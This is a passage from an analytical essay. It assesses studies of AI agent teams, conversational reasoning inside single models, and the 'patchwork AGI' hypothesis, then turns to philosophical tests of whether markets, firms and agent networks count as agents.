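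The crafting task shows how teamwork can hinder agents. To make a wall from diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the available materials and a third to craft the wall. But looking up the recipe takes one step, and every agent can already see the materials, so the first two jobs mostly produced unnecessary messages. Financial analysis is much easier to divide. One agent can study news and regulation while another reads a company's filings and a third examines its operations, and none has to wait for the others.

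It isn't clear that Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal computing. They say they matched total tokens, but they also report that teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times the single agent's budget. They list almost the same average success rate for single agents and hybrid teams, yet single agents had about five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens. Extra computing may therefore explain part of the teams' gain in financial analysis. It can't explain why teams did so badly at crafting, though they may have been hurt by having fewer steps per member than a single agent had.

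The experiment also didn't test a simple vote. Independent teams come closest, but the system did not count how many members gave each answer, so their poor scores don't show that voting fails. An earlier study by Smit and others, which Kim and colleagues cite, found that debate between agents doesn't reliably beat asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

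They also conclude that a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold correctly predicted the outcome in 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line benchmarks, but decentralised teams still outperformed single agents on office tasks, where single agents already scored 63%. The statistical support is also weaker than it first appears, because their direct estimate of how the benefit of extra agents shrinks does not hold up under their stricter checks. The result that holds up best is that tasks which are easy for one agent also tend to be easy for teams. If the threshold is roughly right, teams will lose their advantage on any fixed set of tasks as models improve, and researchers will need harder tasks to find one.

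As with the three advisers, mixing different models helps a team only if the benefit of members making different mistakes outweighs the harm from including weaker members. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while decentralised ones scored 2 points higher.

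Larger teams also have more messages to handle. In a test with up to nine agents, teams of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight members, though their total use kept rising as they grew. Neither result is a general limit on team size. Sumner could run 64 instances of Claude at once because he had divided the code into pieces that the instances could translate separately.

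### Why teams of agents fail

In 2025 Cemri and colleagues studied records of AI teams at work to find out how they fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they labelled more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks for running such teams and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a breakdown based on a smaller set of just over 200 records. Problems with system design or the task description made up 42% of failures, misunderstandings and conflicts between agents 37%, and poor checking of results 21%.

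Only the misunderstandings and conflicts are specific to teams. A single agent can also ignore its instructions or fail to check its answer, so the breakdown doesn't show how many of these failures a single agent would have avoided. Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't fix the problems, since capable people also fail in a badly organised company. But *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version of the study, covering five frameworks and 150 tasks, in which clearer roles and better coordination weren't enough by themselves either.

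Anthropic's engineers had similar trouble with early versions of their research system. The lead agent sometimes created 50 helpers for a simple question. When it asked for research on the computer chip shortage without giving details, one helper investigated the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others did the same work on current supply chains. The engineers improved coordination by teaching the lead agent to give more precise instructions, which suggests that some of these failures are fairly easy to correct.

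Other failures have little to do with collaboration. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework in which a model must first list the members of its team in a fixed format. With a small Qwen model, formatting errors caused 57% of the failures on a mathematics benchmark. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, the formatting requirement is an auxiliary factor.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a more direct comparison from the same year, in which Xu and others found that single agents with the same tools and retrieved information as teams often matched or beat them at a much lower cost. Anthropic's account lacks such a comparison. The result suggests that some of the gains other researchers attribute to teamwork come from better access to information.

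*Coordination as an Architectural Layer* also describes a study of debates in which pressure to agree suppressed correct minority views. The main advantage of discussion over voting is that even a single member who knows the answer has a chance to convince the rest, and agents lose that advantage if they give way to the majority. Another study tested language models on the cooperative games Overcooked and Hanabi. The agents did well when it was clear what everyone knew, and had more difficulty when they had to work out what their partners were thinking.

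### A debate inside one model

It may be possible to get some of the benefits of discussion from a single model. Reasoning models write out long passages of working before they answer, and these passages can read like an argument between several people. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, suggest that this is part of the reason such models do well. (Junsol Kim led this study, and Yubin Kim led the one on teams of agents.)

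The researchers collected the written reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems and compared it with the output of related models that don't reason at length. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify four signs of conversation: asking a question and then answering it, changing perspective, disagreeing, and reconciling opposed views. Its counts agreed reasonably well with those of a human rater. After adjusting for the greater length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the researchers found that it was about 35 percentage points more likely than the comparison model's output to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain changes of perspective. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene."

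Gemini also estimated how many voices each passage contained, and found five in the chemistry example. To check these estimates, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates closely tracked the true numbers of speakers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this didn't test whether Gemini would recognise a single author writing in several voices. It would probably find several voices in a scene from a play written by one person.

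Kim and colleagues then tested whether conversation helps with reasoning or merely accompanies it. They used a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of components. One component tends to be active when a speaker expresses surprise or realises something, as with the word "Oh!". The researchers strengthened it while the model solved 1,024 problems from a number game called Countdown. In one such problem, a player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the component in the opposite direction lowered accuracy slightly, to 23.8%.

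This is a large effect, and because the researchers changed the component themselves, it is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. It is weaker evidence that conversation in general improves reasoning, because strengthening a randomly chosen conversational component raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from something particular to expressions of surprise. Writing "Oh!" or "Wait" may make the model more likely to recheck its work, and it did make nearly six more checks per problem. In the researchers' statistical analysis, though, checking and the other problem-solving habits they measured accounted for only about a fifth of the gain, so much of it is still unexplained.

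In a separate experiment on how conversational reasoning develops in training, Kim and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for correct answers to Countdown problems and for using the right format, but not for writing in dialogue. The model still began to write questions to itself and objections to its earlier suggestions. After 120 training steps it was writing sentences such as "Maybe we can try using negative numbers", and Gemini identified two distinct characters. Kim and colleagues see "we" as a sign that the characters recognise themselves as a group, but one word is weak evidence for this, since mathematicians also write "we" when they are working alone.

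Before the main training began, they also trained some models on examples of dialogue and others on single-voice examples, using the same problems and correct answers. After 40 steps, the Qwen model trained on dialogue was right about 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the one trained on a single voice. With a small Llama model, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. Examples written as dialogue evidently help models learn, at least for small models and simple tasks. The dialogues may also have contained more checking and more alternative solutions than the single-voice examples, which would explain part of the difference.

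Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Their results show several perspectives in a modest sense, because the model considers alternatives and criticises them, and this goes along with better answers, but they don't show several thinkers. All the voices come from the same network, with the same gaps in its training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent members. Each voice can also draw on everything the others have written, whereas Anthropic's helpers each read material that the others have never seen. A single model can't reproduce that advantage just by writing in more voices.

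If a single model can already object to its own ideas, several copies of it may gain little by debating. This may be one reason debate so often fails to beat simpler methods, though none of these studies tested this explanation directly. Researchers could test it by comparing a debating team with a single reasoning model given the same number of tokens, then repeating the comparison with dialogue suppressed in the single model's reasoning. If the team did better only in the second comparison, the single model had probably been getting the benefits of debate on its own.

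## Could general intelligence belong to a network rather than one model?

Most experiments on AI teams test whether a group outperforms its members at one kind of task. General intelligence also requires breadth, and a group could be broad even if each of its members was narrow. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI may first appear as such a group. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Their "patchwork AGI" is a network of agents that meets this definition together, although no single agent does. People who test one model at a time might not notice if such a network appeared.

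### A service that creates services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed a similar idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). He suggested that researchers think of advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task, such as translating documents. He thought they too often pictured it as a mind pursuing its own goals.

A collection of narrow AI services isn't obviously general, because someone can always think of a task that no service covers. Drexler replies that AI research and development also consists of tasks that AI could automate. Once one service can develop others, according to a LessWrong summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, the collection can respond to an unfamiliar task by training a new system or combining existing services. If a hospital needed to sort handwritten letters in Welsh, for example,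 the development service could train a system to read the handwriting and connect it to an existing translator. Drexler called the result Comprehensive AI Services. According to his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), "comprehensive" serves the same purpose in this name as "general" does in AGI.

This argument puts most of the generality in the service that develops other services. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so a service that could produce a competent service for any task would come close to meeting his definition by itself. Drexler expects the automation of research to draw on many specialised tools, so the development service might be a collection too. But then we would need to know whether those tools cover every kind of development work, which is much like the original question.

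### How a patchwork would work

Tomašev and colleagues start from the uneven skills of AI agents. A model may solve a doctoral-level problem but fail at an easy one. Agents also differ in their tools and in the software around them, so one agent can often do what another can't. In a patchwork of agents, a router sends each task to the agent with the best skills or tools for it. If no agent is good enough, the network divides the task or has several agents work on it together.

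The agents first have to find and understand one another, so shared protocols matter. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives models a standard way to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol does something similar for communication between agents. *Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that uses both kinds of standard and is meant to host millions of agents. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its provider and abilities. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills. They also warn that a better router could suddenly make a network much more capable, even if none of its agents had changed.

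The economic argument for a network is that the best models are too expensive for most jobs. Suppose a leading model costs $1 a job, while a small one costs 5 cents but can do only 80% of the jobs. A router that always chose the cheapest model able to do the job would reduce the average cost to 24 cents. The saving explains why a company would use a network, but since the leading model could do every job in this example, it doesn't show that the network can do anything its best model can't.

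Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the stronger claim with a financial report. Agent A takes charge and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines the results into a summary. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the group can do financial analysis although no single agent can.

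But these agents differ mainly in their tools. If Agent D could also search the web and read filings, it might be able to write the whole report. In the experiment by Kim, Gu and colleagues, dividing financial analysis among several agents seemed to help, but a single agent with the same tools was still fairly capable. A fair test of a patchwork therefore has to give each member all the network's tools.

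### A test with a pass mark

Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough domains to count as general. They would also track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and watch for "intelligence cores", stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Anyone applying these criteria must decide how many tasks and domains are enough.

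The main criterion also misses part of what they describe. A network might have three agents, one good only at language, one only at mathematics and one only at images. With a good router, the network would be broader than any of its members, but each question it answered would be one that a single member could have answered alone. A test should therefore measure breadth separately from the ability to combine skills.

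One possible test uses the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues list. Testers write 100 new tasks in each domain, all of which a well-educated adult can do, and another 100 that combine domains, such as reading a photographed chart and calculating a trend from it. They fix the network's membership and computing budget in advance. The network passes if:

- it solves at least 90% of the tasks in every domain and at least 90% of the combined tasks
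- each member, working alone with all the tools and the entire budget, solves fewer than 70% of the tasks in at least three domains
- no member working alone solves more than half of the combined tasks.

The exact numbers are arbitrary, but choosing them beforehand prevents anyone from adjusting them to fit the result. Copies of the same model should count as one member, because a single copy with the whole budget can do in sequence what a hundred copies do at once, and counting the copies separately would give them credit for speed. Testers should also repeat the test over several months, since Tomašev and colleagues ask for tasks that the network solves routinely.

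A stable core shouldn't count toward passing the test, because a network that sends spam might have one too. The core can help testers decide which agents to include, and they can check their choice by removing it and seeing whether the score falls.

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how agents might settle into stable roles. Pairs of agents repeatedly choose whether to go or to defer. If both go, each loses 1 point, and if both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, for an average of 4. Agents with no way to agree on roles end up choosing at random and average 2.5. Each agent's past choices affect its reputation, which affects what it does next. Once this feedback is strong enough, some agents become leaders and others followers. This can happen in steps or all at once,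 and a platform might be able to detect it in advance from how the agents' reputations vary. The model gives a reason to expect that agents could organise themselves suddenly, but general intelligence requires much more than agreeing on who goes first.

A network would fail the test if it fell short of the threshold in any domain, or if one member did nearly as well alone. The broader prediction that AGI will arrive first as a patchwork would be wrong if a single model reached 90% in every domain before any network of narrower agents did. Tomašev and colleagues claim only that a patchwork may come first, so a single model getting there first wouldn't contradict them, but their hypothesis would then explain little about how AGI began.

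### People, firms and markets

People might do some of the network's work. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the agents set the objectives, coordinated the work and used people only for narrow or physical jobs. A network that designed a chemical and paid a technician to mix it could qualify. One that needed a chemist to choose the best of 50 designs probably wouldn't, since choosing well is much of the job. But they also describe AGI as an economy of agents in which the main human role is "orchestration and verification", which seems to fail their own condition. Testers can record what people contribute, then repeat the test without the human choices and corrections. If the score falls sharply, the ability belonged to the people and machines together.

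Many firms would also meet the first and third requirements. A large engineering company can do work in every domain on the list, and it regularly finishes projects that no employee could finish alone. It fails the second requirement because its employees are already generally intelligent. That is a good reason not to call the company a patchwork, but it doesn't make the company any less capable. Someone who calls a network of machines intelligent because of what it can do should also call an equally capable company intelligent.

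Most markets fail for a different reason. The test requires a system that accepts new tasks and returns answers within a budget. The price of wheat reflects what thousands of farmers and bakers know, but nobody can ask the wheat market to translate a letter. An online marketplace for freelance work comes closer, since a customer can post almost any task there, but each freelancer is already generally intelligent. If narrow AI agents replaced all the freelancers and the marketplace still passed, it would be a patchwork AGI.

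### What "human scale" means

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think that comparisons with human intelligence are confused from the start. They write that "human scale" is unclear because human intelligence is "already a collective property, not an individual one". In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting people. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They expect AI to advance similarly, through societies of people and agents.

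Evans and colleagues are right that nobody develops modern science alone, but that doesn't mean an individual can't possess what a society has learned. They describe language models as trained on the accumulated results of human social thinking, so one model may have absorbed much of what a society worked out. The "societies of thought" study, which they rely on and two of them co-wrote, found apparent debates inside single models.

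The human scale is uncertain partly because details are left out, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to supply them. It sets AGI at roughly the level of the median individual on most cognitive tasks. For artificial superintelligence (ASI), it uses a collective standard, requiring a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. It fixes the date because people with better tools can do more, and could in principle do any task by first inventing a superintelligence. Nobody could run this comparison, but it specifies the group, its tools and its time limit. The paper, to which Legg and Hutter contributed, also allows a single ASI to consist of millions of instances.

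Rodriguez Louro and Rodger start from the same premise as Evans and colleagues but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They infer that comparing AI with human intelligence is a "category error". They argue that AI systems have no lived experience to give words meaning, and no awareness or accountability. They add that the training data represent a small part of humanity, since about 80% of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages. They see no evidence that machines can take part in collective human life, so they regard claims that AI will surpass human intelligence as hype.

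The two pairs of conclusions differ because they also assume different things about what it takes to participate. For Evans and colleagues, someone participates by performing a role. A court can function no matter who serves as judge, as long as that person does a judge's job. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger require participants to understand what they are doing and to answer for it. The example of the Sumerian scribe doesn't settle which view is right. He may have misunderstood the economy, but he knew what grain was, and his superiors could hold him responsible for a false entry.

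Performing the role is enough if the question is what a network can do. If an agent finds a real error in a proof, mathematicians can fix the proof whether or not the agent understands proofs as they do. Accountability matters a great deal when we decide who should be a judge, but its absence doesn't show that a system will get the answer wrong. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also point out that AI depends on human correction. Scientists depend on it too, through the peer review that Rodriguez Louro and Rodger cite as an example of collective intelligence.

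### The mathematical case for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, try to show mathematically that specialists will outperform a single model. They begin with the "Average Trap". Suppose a model has one adjustable number, which should be 0 for translation and 10 for accounting. If the model trains equally on both tasks, it may end up at 5, which suits neither. But a large model has billions of adjustable numbers and can usually identify the task from the request, so it may not have to compromise. Their next step assumes a model large enough to fit all its training data, which makes the trap much less of a problem.

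That step is about how much data learning requires. Liao and colleagues imagine that the world as a whole has many dimensions, which are roughly the separate features that an answer might depend on, but that each kind of task involves only a few. With N training examples, the errors shrink roughly as follows:

single model: N^(−1/D)

specialists: K × N^(−1/d)

D is the number of dimensions overall, d is the number in the most complex kind of task, and K is the number of specialists. If D is 20 and d is 4, the single model needs about a million (2^20) times as much data to halve its error, while the specialists need 16 (2^4) times as much.

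The difference is enormous because the specialists receive tasks that someone has already separated, a way to pick out the few features that matter, and a nearly perfect router. The single model gets none of this and has to learn as if all 20 dimensions mattered everywhere. But Liao and colleagues define the world so that the data already have the simpler structure, which a single model might discover during training. Its error could then shrink much faster, and Liao and colleagues would need to show that this can't happen.

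Liao and colleagues count the success of "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each input to a few of their many internal sub-networks, as support for their theory. But developers train and sell each of these as a single model, so the theory may support dividing a system into parts without supporting the use of separate agents. Liao and colleagues reply that agents can also use tools, reason over many steps and pass work along a chain. A single agent can do the first two, so only the third requires a team.

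The calculation also leaves out the benefit a single model gets from what tasks have in common. At one point Liao and colleagues assume that different tasks use entirely separate features, but real models seem to share a lot between tasks. Claude, for example, reuses some of its mechanisms for addition in tasks that don't look like arithmetic. When skills overlap like this, specialists trained on separate parts of the data miss what they could have learned from the other parts.

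Liao and colleagues also claim that there is a best number of specialists, since too few don't specialise enough and too many are hard to route between. However, the part of their formula that is supposed to fall as specialists are added is multiplied by K, the number of specialists, so it rises unless dividing the work further makes the hardest task simpler.

For chains of agents, the result holds only if the arrangement is well designed, and Liao and colleagues blame poor design when real teams fail. If designers could recognise a good arrangement only by its success, the theory would be impossible to refute. But Liao and colleagues also give some testable advice, such as placing a checking agent after a long chain of work.

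Liao and colleagues and Nie and colleagues, two teams with three members in common, both use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that no single model can be good at everything. But the theorem also applies to networks, since a router and its specialists together make up one method.

### Specialists or copies?

Genewein and colleagues consider a later stage, when the members of a collective are already AGIs, and ask whether they could together become an ASI. The AGIs might buy and sell services in a market, or work under central control. Large companies need layers of managers because a human chief executive can't talk to every employee. An AI chief executive perhaps could, so it might run a huge organisation with far fewer layers.

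They think that human organisations gain mainly from doing many things in parallel and from having members with different specialities. They write that specialisation in today's AI collectives is "often superficial". Developers typically give copies of a general model different instructions, and much of the gain comes from working in parallel. Sumner's project fits this description, since instances of Claude wrote and reviewed the code. The agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also appear to have run on one unreleased model. Even in Holos, every agent starts from the same basic template, although the platform then gives agents different tools and language models of different strengths.

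The patchwork hypothesis needs members that are narrow in different ways, but single models are becoming more general. Drexler wrote just before companies began to adapt large language models to thousands of different jobs, and single models have since taken over much work that once needed separate programs. For example, GPT-5 could do some of the listening tasks set by Hendrycks and colleagues, while GPT-4 could do none. Tomašev and colleagues support their claim that skills are patchy by noting that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks, but METR has since measured horizons several times longer for leading models. If Kim, Gu and colleagues are right that teams lose their advantage as single agents get better, this progress also weakens the case for dividing the work.

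None of these results directly compares a current leading model with a team of real specialists. But they are evidence that the first system to pass a broad test is more likely to be one general model with tools and memory, perhaps running as many copies, than a network of narrow agents.

Developers still have reasons to build varied networks. Small models will probably remain cheaper for routine jobs, and a hospital may let only its own agent read its records. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, add that varied groups are less likely to settle on a wrong answer too early. Most doctors once believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept investigating bacteria and turned out to be right. A thousand copies of one model might all have dropped the idea. A developer could tell some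 of them to keep pursuing it, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far different instructions can make up for identical training.

Researchers could test this by comparing a thousand copies of a leading model, given varied instructions, with a mixed team of models from different developers on the same budget. The test should include problems where the most popular hypothesis is wrong. If the mixed team consistently did better, even though each of its models did worse than the leading one when working alone, that would be good evidence that a network can gain something from combining different models that it can't gain from more copies of one.

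## When does a distributed system count as an agent?

A network of machines might one day do everything a person can do and still not want anything. Markets already show that a system can do something difficult without aiming to do it. Suppose that when wheat costs p dollars a bushel, bakers want to buy 100 − 5p thousand bushels and farmers offer 5p thousand. The amounts match at $10. If a drought reduces the farmers' offer to 3p thousand, the amounts match at $12.50, and bakers buy less. A planner would struggle to find such prices for a whole economy, but the farmers who want income and the bakers who want flour are not trying to make the amounts match, and neither is anyone else in the wheat market.

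A test of capability therefore can't show whether a group of AI systems is an agent with aims of its own. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed other tests, which don't always give the same result.

### Predicting a system from its aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested treating a system as an agent when doing so helps predict what it will do, an approach he called the "intentional stance". If a friend believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, we can predict that she will take an umbrella, even if we know nothing about her neurons. According to *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024), Dennett saw no point in asking whether the system is also "really" autonomous.

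A firm does well on this test. If we know that a chain of bakeries wants profit and expects a rival to open nearby, we can guess that it will cut its prices without knowing who will suggest it. Attributing an aim to the wheat market, however, adds nothing. We could correctly predict the effect of a drought by saying that the market "wants" balance, but we could make the same prediction from the figures for supply and demand alone.

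Anthropic's team of research agents, in which a lead agent sends helpers to search for information, is more like the firm. Someone who knows that the team is looking for a list of board members can predict that it will try another source when a web page is missing and stop when the list is complete.

The test is too easy to pass if we can invent any aim we like for the system. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that any behaviour fits an agent that is equally happy with every outcome. They count something as a "non-trivial" agent only if its behaviour also changes in response to changes elsewhere.

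They then measured how well a single aim predicts the behaviour of a group. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries vote on how much their own country should pollute. Each citizen gains from pollution at home, up to a point, and loses from the world total. Jørgensen and colleagues replaced each country's citizens with one imaginary agent that tries to maximise

A × own pollution − B × (own pollution)² − D × (world pollution)²

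If two such countries both have A = 12, B = 1 and D = 1, and each does the best it can given what the other does, each pollutes 2 units. If a campaign then lowers A to 9 in one of them, that country cuts its pollution to 1 unit, and the other raises its own to 2.5, because an extra unit does less harm when the total is lower.

The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and checked whether predictions of this kind matched the votes. The answer depended on the voting rule:

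| Voting rule | Change in error, compared with predicting no change |
|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, which charges voters for their effect on others | 95.0% smaller |
| Median, in which the middle preference wins | 88.6% smaller |
| Random dictator, in which one citizen decides for everyone | 9.3% larger |

So the way a group makes decisions can affect how much it behaves like a single agent. This is a proof of concept, and real countries do far more than vote on pollution. The result for random dictators may also be poor partly because it is hard to fit a model to such erratic outcomes.

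### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. They deny that a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right therefore gets it the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left only 30%. If the ice made the mouse slide the wrong way three-quarters of the time, these figures would swap. A mouse that had learned about the change would start going left, which suggests that it had been going right to get the cheese.

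An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, they hold that a finished system trained by reward is generally not an agent, because it no longer learns, but that the system that includes the training process is.

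This does not necessarily exclude language models, whose training is also over, because an AI agent can respond to new information without further training. If a search tool began to ignore everything after the first word of a query, Anthropic's lead agent might notice the poor results and tell its helpers to put the company's name first. The team would then pass, though someone would have to run the experiment to find out. A firm passes more clearly. Kenton and colleagues expect it to change its prices if it learns that its customers' sensitivity to price has changed.

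The wheat market also seems to pass when bakers become more sensitive to its price, since the price then changes. A speculative bubble is a harder case. In a market, the price rises when buyers want more than sellers offer. This normally restores the balance, because a higher price puts buyers off. In a bubble, a higher price attracts buyers, who expect it to rise further. The price keeps rising by the same rule even though this now makes the imbalance worse, just as the thermostat keeps following its rule with the rewired heater. The officials who run an exchange may suspend trading, so a market and its managers together might pass.

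*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the test for leaving the term "mechanisms" undefined. Kenton and colleagues distinguish events, such as one move by the mouse, from the mechanisms that govern them, such as its rule for choosing a direction. Researchers can describe the same system with or without mechanisms, and the test may find an agent only in the description that includes them. The result for the wheat market depends on a similar choice, because someone who included the traders' expectations in the market's rule could say that the rule had changed during the bubble. The paper also describes the method as theoretical and not usable in practice.

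### Acting by norms of its own

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde look for agency in how a system works, which they think is better evidence than behaviour alone. They set three conditions:

- The system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, whereas a cell builds and repairs its own membrane.
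- It must be a source of activity. When a cat pulls her kitten close to warm it, the kitten benefits, but the mother is the one acting. The system needn't supply most of the energy, since a gliding bird can let the wind carry it and steer with small movements.
- It must act by norms of its own. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they don't serve any goal of hers.

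A bacterium that swims towards food meets all these conditions. It dies without enough food, so nobody else has to decide what counts as success.

The wheat market does not count as an agent. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) contrasts the goals of agents with the equilibria of other systems. After the drought, the market settles at an equilibrium of $12.50. If the price were stuck at $14, farmers would have wheat they couldn't sell, but the market would not have failed at any goal of its own.

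It is harder to say whether a firm meets the conditions. Tomczyk argues that some human groups do, because their members create the norms that govern their behavior. Even a queue has some power over its members, since the people in it can make a newcomer go to the back, which none of them could do without the shared norm.

John Mingers objects that a living cell produces its own parts, while a group doesn't produce its members, who can leave or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann tried to avoid this problem by treating communications as the parts of a group, since one communication leads to another. Mingers replies that Luhmann doesn't explain how interactions between people give rise to these communications. A defender of firms could also say that a firm does produce its accountants and managers, in the sense that it recruits and trains people for those roles.

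Anthropic's team of research agents fails more clearly. Anthropic's engineers decide which agents belong to it, a user gives it a goal, and it stops when the task is done. Luhmann's idea might help it meet the first condition, since each agent's message prompts another, but the goal would still come from outside. A network would come much closer if it earned the money for its own servers, replaced agents that stopped working and would shut down if it went bankrupt. Tomczyk doesn't rule out artificial agents, but her argument for human groups relies on living members to supply the norms, so it doesn't apply to a team of machines.

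Even these conditions leave the observer some choice. Fred Cummins points out that if we treat the cat and her kitten as a single system, the source of the movement is inside it, and the pair qualifies as an agent.

The results for the three examples are as follows:

| System | Intentional stance | Causal test | Barandiaran's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of bakeries | Passes | Passes | Disputed |
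| Wheat market | Fails, since supply and demand predict just as well | Fails, unless we include its managers | Fails |
| Anthropic's research team | Passes during a task | Probably passes | Fails |

The team gets mixed results because a system can effectively pursue an aim it did not set. The intentional stance and the causal test are more useful for predicting what the team will do next, while Barandiaran's conditions are more useful for judging whether the team has any stake in the outcome.

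### When a committee overrules its members

None of these tests was designed to show how a group's view could differ from its members' views. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain this with the "discursive dilemma". Imagine a committee of three that will approve a drug only if it works and is safe:

| | The drug works (P) | The drug is safe (Q) | It works and is safe (P and Q) |
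|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. If each of the three members tossed one coin to decide P and another to decide Q, this would happen in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9% of the time.

The committee can avoid the contradiction by voting only on P and Q and then drawing the conclusion. It will then approve the drug, although Ben and Cleo both think it shouldn't. Or it can follow the majority on the conclusion and reject the drug, but then it has to deny that the drug works or that it is safe, and a majority believes each claim. So to be consistent, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit take this as a reason to regard some groups as agents in their own right.

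*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes how List built on this theory. He defines an intentional agent as something that represents both how things are and how it would like them to be, and acts on both. In his view, suitably organised firms, courts and states really are agents. The bakery chain's accounts and sales forecasts could serve as its picture of the world, and its business plan as its aims. The price of wheat carries information about the harvest, but nothing in the market serves as a plan.

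In 2021 List drew a parallel between group agents and AI systems, because both can pursue goals without being human. His definition of an agent doesn't require a brain or a body, so it could cover a single AI agent or a team. It doesn't require much sophistication either. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) notes that List and Pettit use a simple robot as a standard example of an agent, and that many AI systems would immediately qualify.

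In machine learning, a pair of components can have an aim that neither has alone. In an "actor-critic" system, the actor's only aim is to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic's only aim is to predict the resulting reward accurately. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple version, the two together act as one agent that maximises the reward.

### Is group agency only shorthand?

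A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that talk of a group's beliefs is only shorthand for what individuals do. To the sceptic, all that happened in the drug case is that three people voted and combined their votes by a rule they had agreed on. Jørgensen and colleagues themselves say that people usually mean statements like "country A wants X" as approximations. In their simulation, individual citizens' votes produce every result, so the model with one agent per country can only be a simpler way to predict those votes.

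Dave Elder-Vass, whose work Tomczyk discusses, replies that explaining how a group's powers arise doesn't make them disappear. We can explain almost anything by how its parts interact. For example, we can explain how a heart pumps blood by what its cells do, but few people would say "the heart" is just shorthand for those cells.

This is a good defence of groups as real things with effects of their own, but neither it nor the discursive dilemma shows that groups are agents. A spreadsheet that counted the votes on P and Q and derived the conclusion from them would also reach a conclusion that Ben and Cleo reject, and nobody would say that it believed in the drug. The dilemma shows that a committee's view can't be shorthand for what most members think about the same question. To count as an agent, the committee would also have to act on its view and keep its later decisions consistent with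 it.

### Models as markets and bureaucracies

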